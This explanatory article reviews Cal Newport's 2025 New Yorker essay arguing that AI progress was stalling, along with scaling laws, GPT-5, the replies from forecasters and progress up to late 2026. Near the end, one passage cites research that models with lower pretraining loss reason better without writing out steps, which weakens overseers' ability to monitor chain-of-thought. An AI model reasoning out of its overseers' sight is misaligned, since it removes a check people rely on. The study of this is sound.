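# Cal Newport's "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?": the essay, the replies and what followed

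## What did the essay argue, and what future did it describe?

Cal Newport's essay *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker on 12 August 2025, argued that large language models had stopped improving in large leaps. Developers train these models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then adapt them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Newport described a near future in which the models improve gradually and the job market avoids mass disruption. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years. The heads of OpenAI and Meta, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, had claimed that their companies were close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything.

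Newport is a computer science professor at Georgetown University and a contributing writer for The New Yorker. For the essay, he interviewed three critics of the A.I. industry: Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University; Ed Zitron, a technology analyst and podcaster; and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote a well-known critique of early language models.

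Newport was responding to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". GPT-5 combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering, and a router that chooses between them. The launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists misleading performance graphs, usage limits, a malfunctioning router and the sudden withdrawal of older models that ChatGPT users had relied on. Some of the public disappointment that Newport took as a sign of stalled progress was therefore a reaction to these product problems, and is little evidence of what the model could do.

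### The scaling law

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, they take real text, cut it off at arbitrary points and have the model guess the next word. After each guess, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more likely. Repeating this over much of the text on the internet gives the model its general knowledge and abilities. Post-training then refines the model. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. In *AI CEOs Keep Talking… But Should We Believe Them?*, a podcast episode from a couple of weeks after the essay, Newport explains that he also uses "post-training" for methods that let a model compute for longer before it answers, without changing its parameters.

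Newport traces the industry's confidence to January 2020 and a team at OpenAI that included Amodei. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is a measure of prediction error: the lower it is, the less the next word surprises the model. Many specialists at the time expected that a model beyond a certain size would memorise its training text and do badly on anything new. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss kept falling as long as the data grew with the model, by roughly five times for every eightfold increase in size. For a model of the best size for its computing budget, the loss followed a simple formula:

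L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used for training ("compute" for short) and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. The constant cancels out when the losses at two amounts of compute are divided. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11 percent.

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.00. Ten times the compute reduces it to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38 and a thousand times to 2.12. If the original training run used one unit of compute, the first improvement, of 0.33, takes nine more units, while the third, of 0.26, takes nine hundred more. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* finds the same ratio in the graphs of Kaplan and colleagues and describes "extreme diminishing returns".

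The essay describes a different curve. Newport calls the power law "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick", a line that runs flat and then shoots up, and takes it to imply that bigger models would become "shockingly good". The real curve has the opposite shape, with the easiest gains at the start. On the podcast Newport comes closer, comparing it to a hockey stick turned upside down, but later in the same episode he describes a curve that is "getting steeper". Kaplan and colleagues wrote that power laws mean diminishing returns, and that the trend must eventually level off because no model can predict language perfectly. Newport ends the essay with a passage from their appendix on the lack of any theory behind the laws, which he presents as a warning that later coverage missed. He does not mention the warning in the body of the paper that bears most directly on his argument.

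A reader who mistakenly thinks the scaling law predicts accelerating gains will take a disappointing model as proof that the law has failed. But the law describes diminishing returns, so anyone who expects each tenfold increase in spending to bring a dramatic drop in error will be disappointed even if the law holds. To show that it had broken, someone would have to measure a loss well above the curve, and Newport cites no such measurement for his claim that the scaling laws "worked until they didn’t".

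The hockey stick still has some support, because a model's loss does not measure its usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on real tasks, and suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in performance. GPT-3 seemed to confirm this. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), it could do tasks for which it had no specific training after seeing a few examples or none, an ability mostly absent in its predecessor, GPT-2. Such jumps were real, but the formula gives no way to predict them or to tell when they will stop.

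### From scaling to slowdown

Newport's case begins with the claim that scale produced the leaps to GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. He writes that GPT-3 was ten times larger than GPT-2, but it was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The figure of ten probably comes from the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which compares GPT-3 with the largest earlier model of the same general type, by then no longer GPT-2.

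The slip makes scaling look more effective than it was. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies that, with enough data, a tenfold increase in parameters would lower the loss by about 16 percent, while the actual increase would lower it by about 30 percent. Repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have required another increase by a similar factor, which is useful to remember when judging the two models that Newport presents as evidence that scaling had run out.

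One was OpenAI's Orion model. The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's models were improving more slowly, and the essay quotes its finding that Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, adds that Orion did not consistently beat its predecessor at programming. The other was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in pretraining but, Newport writes, did not significantly outperform its competitors. In *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI claimed ten times the compute of previous leading models; Newport says on the podcast that his own sources put it at five to ten times that of GPT-4. Even a tenfold increase implies a fall in loss of only about 11 percent on the 2020 curve, so one would expect a model only somewhat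 better than its rivals.

The essay's account of Orion ends in November 2024 and treats the model as a failure. It does not mention that OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5, so its results were public by August. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, cites two former OpenAI employees who said that the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5 but chose a more modest name when it did not improve greatly across the board. This supports Newport's argument, but the scores that OpenAI published in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) are more mixed. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-4o, an existing general model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model that owed its strengths to post-training.

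| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (multilingual) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin in science and mathematics, so a larger pretraining run still helped. But Kahn reports that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. In mathematics and on one of the coding tests, post-training had improved results far more than extra scale did, which partly explains why the companies changed course.

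Newport presents that change as a retreat. In his account, with scaling in trouble, OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and then a string of models such as o3-mini-high and o4-mini, each with its own mix of post-training techniques. Anthropic did much the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, and xAI with Grok 4. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, spoke of "the emergence of a new scaling law". Newport says xAI relied on scale until Grok 3 disappointed and only then took up post-training, but xAI's launch announcement already credits Grok 3's reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning. If Grok 3 failed to stand out, pretraining alone cannot be blamed, because xAI had used both methods.

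### The car metaphor

The essay then argues that post-training gives narrower gains. Newport compares pretraining to producing a car and post-training to souping it up. In this analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when the next, faster car failed to appear, the engineers became mechanics. Their work can improve a Camry a good deal, but "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari".

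Newport offers thin evidence for this. A YouTube reviewer found GPT-5 better than earlier OpenAI models at building a chess game and writing a video script, but worse than GPT-4o at making a thumbnail image and a party invitation. OpenAI needed more than two dozen charts to show that GPT-5 was an improvement, after needing none for GPT-4. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones. Newport also cites two papers that cast doubt on whether reasoning models can solve problems unlike those in their training.

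Newport makes a better argument on the podcast. He explains that this kind of reinforcement learning needs questions with known answers. Programming and some kinds of mathematics suit it well, because a computer can check whether code runs or a solution is right, and those are the areas where the models had jumped ahead. Most office work can't be checked this way. The table above fits this account fairly well: o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics, but no better than GPT-4o on the multilingual test and much worse than either general model on SWE-Lancer.

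Neither the essay nor the podcast establishes that the gains must stay narrow. The metaphor presupposes it, since a tuned Camry is still a Camry. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it had described pretraining and reasoning as complementary, saying that a model that knew more from pretraining would be a stronger foundation for reasoning and for agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but Newport's conclusion that one should not expect further large leaps follows only if skill on checkable problems does not carry over to other work, and if combining the two kinds of training achieves no more than either does alone.

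### The scenario

The forecast itself takes up a single paragraph near the end of the essay. It opens with a condition, "If these moderate views of A.I. are right", the views being those of Marcus and like-minded critics, who also expected the market for the technology to be far smaller than the industry did. Newport then makes six claims about "the next few years":

- AI tools will improve steadily but gradually.
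- Many people will use them regularly but for limited purposes, such as looking up information, summarising a report or drafting an agenda.
- Certain fields, among them programming and academia, will change dramatically.
- A minority of occupations, such as voice acting and social-media copywriting, might essentially disappear.
- AI may not massively disrupt the job market.
- Superintelligence and similar ideas may come to seem unserious.

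Newport puts no numbers on these predictions. He writes "will" for the first three and "might" or "may" for the rest, so he hedges most on the claims with the most at stake for readers, those about jobs and superintelligence. The last prediction is about opinion as much as technology. The scenario involves more disruption than the essay's title suggests, since it allows for dramatic change in programming and academia. Upheaval in those two fields would therefore not count against it, but rapid improvement in the models or mass displacement across many occupations would.

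The essay also acknowledges that the slowdown may not last. Marcus thinks the industry has relied far too heavily on generative AI, but he told Newport that new techniques could bring artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, as early as the 2030s. On the podcast, Newport says Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Newport expects slower, more piecemeal progress through many separate systems that each take a lot of custom work. The essay also allows that current investment and interest in AI might lead to more complicated systems that could automate jobs even if language models never do. It recommends treating the slowdown as a "reprieve" and using the time to write effective AI regulation and develop the young field of digital ethics.

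### How firmly Newport held the view

Read strictly, the essay describes what would follow if the critics were right. Newport was less guarded elsewhere that August. In his blog post *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, published the week after the essay, he presented the scenario as "a concrete prediction for what to actually expect from this technology". He also wrote that post-training, "it seems", cannot deliver the continued large leaps that the executives' forecasts require, and that readers can safely ignore those forecasts, "at least for now". On the podcast he read the scenario aloud and added, "This is what I think is more likely." He called superintelligence "completely unserious on our current technological trajectory". The six claims can therefore fairly be judged as Newport's own forecast, though someone who read only the magazine could reasonably have taken them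 as a thought experiment.

Newport was firmest on NPR. In *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI*, broadcast on 23 August, he said that the idea of making models much smarter by making them bigger "has stopped working across the board". That goes beyond the blog post, which describes diminishing returns, and well beyond anything he had shown about the scaling law. He also said that language models were not reliable enough to take control of software and do general business tasks, a claim that is easier to test than most of those in the essay. He said the technology was not good enough to cause 20 percent unemployment or automate half of new white-collar jobs, as some had forecast, and that nobody had a way to make it good enough any time soon. Meanwhile, he expected ordinary users to benefit as companies turned to building tools for particular jobs. He said this was good news for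 people worried about "the next five years", but that the farther future was "a different question".

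## How did forecasters and AI commentators respond?

Most of the commentators were responding to more than Newport's essay. In the same weeks, New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". An article by the journalist Garrison Lovely and a podcast conversation between Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg named the essay or its author, and an AI safety researcher answered Newport directly in a comment on his blog. The others, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the research group Epoch AI, were responding to GPT-5 and the general verdict on it rather than to Newport, though their arguments bear on his case.

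### Old models and new ones

In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, Lovely argued that critics had judged GPT-4 and GPT-5 against different baselines. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people compared it with old technology. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3, which dated from May 2020. By August 2025, rival companies were releasing strong models almost every month, and reviewers compared GPT-5 with competitors only a few months old. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 itself, scoring 69 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, compared with GPT-4's 25. It could also take in about twelve times as much text at once and cost less than a tenth as much.

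New Scientist had claimed that on many benchmarks the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lovely asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, which ones, and Wilkins gave two examples. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three models scored 0, 67 and 93.4 percent. But a model that starts at 86 percent cannot gain another 42 points, a problem known as saturation, in which scores are too close to the maximum for the test to show a large improvement. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed a third as often as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as often as GPT-4, so GPT-5 reduced failures by a larger proportion.

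Harder tests left more room for improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 percent and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent, and OpenAI reported nearly 97 percent for GPT-5 Pro, the most powerful version. These scores rule out a general stall. They are weaker evidence against Newport's narrower claim, because he had already granted that post-training brings jumps in programming and mathematics.

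Lovely also conceded that later gains were almost bound to feel less transformative than the step from GPT-3, which could barely follow instructions, to the models that could, which brought generative AI to the public. Lovely doubted that any company would produce another "GPT-4 moment" until AI could automate AI research. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, disappointment was inevitable because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been so consequential. Lovely put more of the blame on OpenAI, whose chief executive had oversold the model. Lovely argued that the name GPT-5 would probably have seemed better earned if the company had given it to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024.

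### Measuring the pace

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models' time horizons, which makes it easier to compare models released years apart. A model with a two-hour time horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. METR's tasks are mostly in software.

Lovely gave METR's estimates for the three models, along with the gaps between their releases. Dividing each gap by the number of doublings it contained gives the pace:

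| Model | Time horizon | Increase on predecessor | Months since predecessor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | | | |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 33 times | 34 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 times | 29 | 6.1 months |

Lovely looked at the total increases and saw "a relative slowdown", while noting that the second gap was five months shorter. Adjusted for the shorter gap, the pace was slightly faster in the second period, though the difference is too small to mean much. The jump that had astonished ChatGPT's first users, from GPT-3.5's 36 seconds to GPT-4's five minutes, was smaller than either of these.

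Success on such tasks may still overstate a model's value at work. Lovely cited two other METR findings that point this way. In one experiment, AI tools seemed to slow programmers down, though the programmers thought they were faster. In another, code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before anyone could use it.

Epoch AI made the same comparison with slightly different estimates, a 36-fold gain followed by a 25-fold one, which imply doubling times of 6.6 and 6.2 months. Epoch also compared scores on ordinary benchmarks. Few tests suit both GPT-3 and GPT-5, so its researchers looked for ones that the AI community cited widely in each period, especially those on which the older model struggled. They found dramatic gains both times, but choosing tests this way favours large gains. The results show that GPT-5 was much better at things GPT-4 did badly, but they can't establish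 that the two steps were equal, and Epoch itself called the approach naive.

Epoch thought the release schedule might explain why GPT-5 felt like a smaller step. OpenAI had released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, users had already seen GPT-4o, o1 and o3, as well as strong models from other companies, so the improvement reached them gradually. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found that the new model roughly matched Google's and xAI's on advanced science questions and improved on difficult mathematics in line with the trend. These findings are compatible because GPT-5's rivals had also been improving.

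### GPT-5 as evidence about scaling

Newport's argument depended on why GPT-5's gains were modest. If OpenAI had made the model much bigger and gained little, that would support the claim that scaling had stopped working. Mowshowitz argued that this had not happened. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he compared the reaction to GPT-5 with that of January 2025, when a good but unexceptional model from the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced many people that China had caught up. He accepted that OpenAI had botched the launch and overhyped the product, and that the step from o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he argued that August, and again in September, that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to serve a mass audience at low cost, so its reception revealed little about what a larger model could do.

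Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, addressed Newport's scaling argument more directly. The venture-capital firm a16z published his conversation with Torenberg, *Is AI Slowing Down?*, on 14 October 2025, and Labenz re-released it on his podcast as *Is AI Stalling Out?*. He agreed that scaling is not a law of nature and might stop working. His counterexample was GPT-4.5, the large model that Newport's essay called Orion and treated as a failure. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the o3 generation of models scored about 50 percent and GPT-4.5 about 65 percent, so the bigger model correctly answered nearly a third of what the others had missed. Labenz suspected that companies had found a cheaper source of improvement in post-training. Nobody outside the companies had yet seen a model of GPT-4.5's size with the full post-training that GPT-5 received.

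Labenz shared many of Newport's worries about the effects of AI, including that students use it to avoid mental effort, which he admitted to doing himself when programming. But he didn't think those worries supported the reassurance that AI would not get much better. His evidence for continued progress included reasoning models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, whereas GPT-4 had struggled with high-school mathematics. He also described a noughts-and-crosses puzzle that the newest models had only just begun to solve, and only some of the time. Models with such uneven abilities can still be improving.

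In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model. This suggested to him that OpenAI expected weaker returns from more pretraining than from reinforcement learning. That supports the essay's account of why the companies changed course. It does not establish Newport's broader claim on NPR that making models bigger had "stopped working across the board", because a method can still work even when another offers better returns.

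Gary Marcus, one of the critics Newport had interviewed, took GPT-5 as confirmation of his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In an opinion piece for The New York Times that September, he wrote that the model "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". That went further than the evidence allowed, because OpenAI had not scaled the model up much. Marcus also thought artificial general intelligence was very unlikely to arrive by 2027, but he estimated that it would arrive in around eight to fifteen years. Mowshowitz complained that readers of the piece would never have guessed that a leading sceptic expected it so soon.

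### Longer timelines without a plateau

Greenblatt's forecast is the clearest case of someone moving in Newport's direction. Before and after the first eight months or so of 2025, Greenblatt gave these probabilities that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development:

| By the start of | Estimate in early 2025 | Estimate after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2033 | 50% | 45% |

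Greenblatt had thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons had still doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But he thought that a single jump with o3 might explain the acceleration, and he expected a doubling time of about 170 days from then on. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon would double about five times by the start of 2028 and reach roughly 80 hours, or two working weeks.

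Full automation by 2029 would have required several steps to go quickly. Greenblatt gave only about a 25 percent chance that models would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks they could complete would have to double every 96 days. After that milestone, he expected it to take roughly two more years before AI could automate research engineering, the work of building and running experiments. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months. These estimates already allowed for AI speeding up the work.

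The same data made Greenblatt more confident that fairly fast progress would continue, and less inclined to think that AI had levelled off soon after GPT-4. His update therefore counts against the shortest forecasts but does not support a plateau. He did think progress could slow in a way that resembles Newport's argument, with reinforcement learning bringing diminishing returns if the underlying pretrained model stayed the same. Companies had not been scaling up reinforcement learning long enough for him to be confident either way.

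Steve Newman had drafted most of his doubts before GPT-5's release, in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. He found the model so "uneventful" that it changed none of his points, and he added one about how often the system misjudged which questions needed careful thought. One of his older points gives a better reason to expect trouble with post-training than Newport's car metaphor does. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task yields roughly one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded or failed. That is workable for tasks of a few minutes, but very slow for a project that takes a month. People need far less practice. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow.

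Newman offered this as a reason to doubt very short estimates of the time to AGI. He did not argue that models had stopped improving, and he noted that the length of the software tasks they could handle had been doubling about every seven months for over five years.

### Language models and AI in general

In October 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Klein asked about critics who thought progress was stalling well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered by calling them "Johnny-come-lately kids" who should get off his lawn. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport counted himself among those critics and took the answer to mean that only early believers could join the discussion.

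Newport's larger objection was that Yudkowsky had never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. He compared Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour discussing fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first giving the audience any reason to think cloning one is possible.

A commenter on the post who worked on superintelligence safety agreed with Newport that language models were not on the path to superintelligence and that it would not arrive within five years. But the commenter thought Newport had misunderstood Yudkowsky's remark. On this reading, Yudkowsky was talking about people who had only recently heard of AI and assumed that if language models could not reach superintelligence, nothing could. Researchers who hit a limit with one method would look for another. This reading fits better with Newport's own history of the subject, in which Yudkowsky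 was exploring the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT, so his fears cannot have depended on language models.

The researcher then asked Newport whether he thought superintelligence was impossible, almost certainly more than twenty years away, or something that might come sooner. If it might come sooner, the researcher argued, people should prepare for it, as they do for retirement or climate change. The researcher also turned the dinosaur analogy against Newport, arguing that a talk on fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and even the sceptics among them thought it might take only fifteen years. Another reader doubted that such forecasts deserved much weight, since experts had also been too optimistic about self-driving cars and fusion power.

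Newport's forecast for the next few years is still defensible after this exchange, because a new method might well take longer than that. His dismissal of superintelligence is harder to defend, because a slowdown in language models is not a reason to think that no other method will succeed. By September 2026 Newport was drawing this distinction himself. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that "AI is not the same thing as LLMs" (large language models) and argued that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI research in general. He still held that nobody knew how to build superintelligence or whether it was possible, and that if it was, it was "many, many key technical innovations away". This view is closest to the researcher's second position, but Newport gave no date.

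### The reaction in Washington

Lovely and Mowshowitz feared that the US government would make bad decisions if it believed progress had stalled. Two days after GPT-5's release, as Lovely reported, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of catastrophic job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, said people in Washington were already asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was "a failure", though he did not think it was one.

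Lovely also pointed out that shortly after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The H20 is much less powerful for training models than Nvidia's best chips, but still very effective for running them. The timing does not show that the post led to the decision, and Mowshowitz doubted that it did. He thought officials who wanted American companies to sell as many chips as possible had been pursuing that policy for months, and that GPT-5 merely gave them a new talking point.

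Mowshowitz acknowledged that Krishnan's claim would have been reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. But GPT-5 had not proved the claim over the several years that matter for policy. Greenblatt had lengthened his timelines that summer, but he still saw about a one-in-seven chance that AI would be able to take over AI research entirely by the start of 2029.

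## Did language models stop improving?

Language models kept improving. By November 2026, fifteen months after Newport's essay, the best public models could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person a full day, and AI had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But Newport expected a slowdown partly because it is hard to train models for work that a computer can't check, and that is still a weakness.

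### Was GPT-5 a test of scale?

Newport took GPT-5's modest gains as a sign that making models bigger no longer worked, but OpenAI had very probably not made GPT-5 bigger. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations, enough to train GPT-2 a million times, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

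Epoch explained that until the autumn of 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new reasoning methods then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken slow, costly experiments and more training problems than it had, at a time when Anthropic was beating it at coding. Epoch counted only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

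These estimates support Mowshowitz's argument that GPT-5 did not test scale. Other companies had not scaled much further either. Epoch estimated that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, tripling the compute lowers a model's loss by only about 5 percent.

### Does better pretraining still pay?

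In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its pretrained models, going back to GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this measure, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of one). OpenAI ran the test on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use log-perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

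overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. Reversing the logarithm turns each one into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
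| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take one at the later rate. Newport was writing during the slow period, so he had some reason to think pretraining was bringing smaller gains, but he was wrong to expect that to continue.

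The data do not show how much of the improvement came from size. Raschka wanted to see the loss plotted against training compute instead of dates, because better data and better methods also lower it. The fast period had also lasted less than a year. Still, the company would not have produced these figures if pretraining had stopped improving its models.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI models with lower pretraining loss were also better at reasoning when they couldn't write out intermediate steps. This worried the researchers because people who oversee AI systems rely partly on reading those steps, but it is evidence that pretraining improves reasoning as well as general knowledge.

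### The cost of reinforcement learning

Two months after the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord made a stronger case than Newport had for doubting post-training, using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. In the o1 chart, giving the model 100 times as much compute while it answered raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as far. Since each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a similar number of points, going from 20 to 80 percent that way would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart fitted this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raising the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

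Companies could afford this at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total cost of training by about 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that its rivals were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning before the cheap gains ran out.

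Ord's estimate rests on one kind of mathematics test and on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. He also assumed that pretraining had stalled. One critic replied that the returns to pretraining had not become much worse, and OpenAI's 2026 figures support the critic. Even if reinforcement learning is as inefficient as Ord calculated, progress need not plateau if companies keep improving the models they apply it to.

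Both kinds of training seem to have mattered. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's composite index of benchmarks rose about 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. So roughly half the progress came without better pretraining. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' private models.

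### Two papers on reasoning

The essay also relied on two 2025 papers that questioned whether reasoning models could handle unfamiliar problems. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple, tested models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, though they had room for more, and giving them the algorithm did not help.

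Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had confused reasoning with writing out long answers. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could handle 15 discs. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so failing them is meaningless. The objection about length is weaker, because models were already failing at about 10 discs, when the full list of moves would have fitted within their output limit. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

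In the other paper, researchers at Arizona State University trained small language models from scratch on artificial letter puzzles, such as moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They then changed the task, its length or the wording of the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply as the tests became less like the training examples, and the researchers called this kind of reasoning "a brittle mirage". The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that the models were tiny and that the puzzles only required them to follow a fixed rule. Training from scratch let the researchers know exactly what the models had seen, which outsiders can't know about GPT-5. But tests on such small models can't detect abilities that appear only in much larger ones.

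### What models could do by late 2026

An unsolved problem in mathematics is a harder test of unfamiliar reasoning, since no training text contains the solution. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. Newport had granted that post-training helps with mathematics, so his account was consistent with progress in the field. But his metaphor of a tuned Camry implied improvements to a familiar machine rather than results that had long eluded mathematicians.

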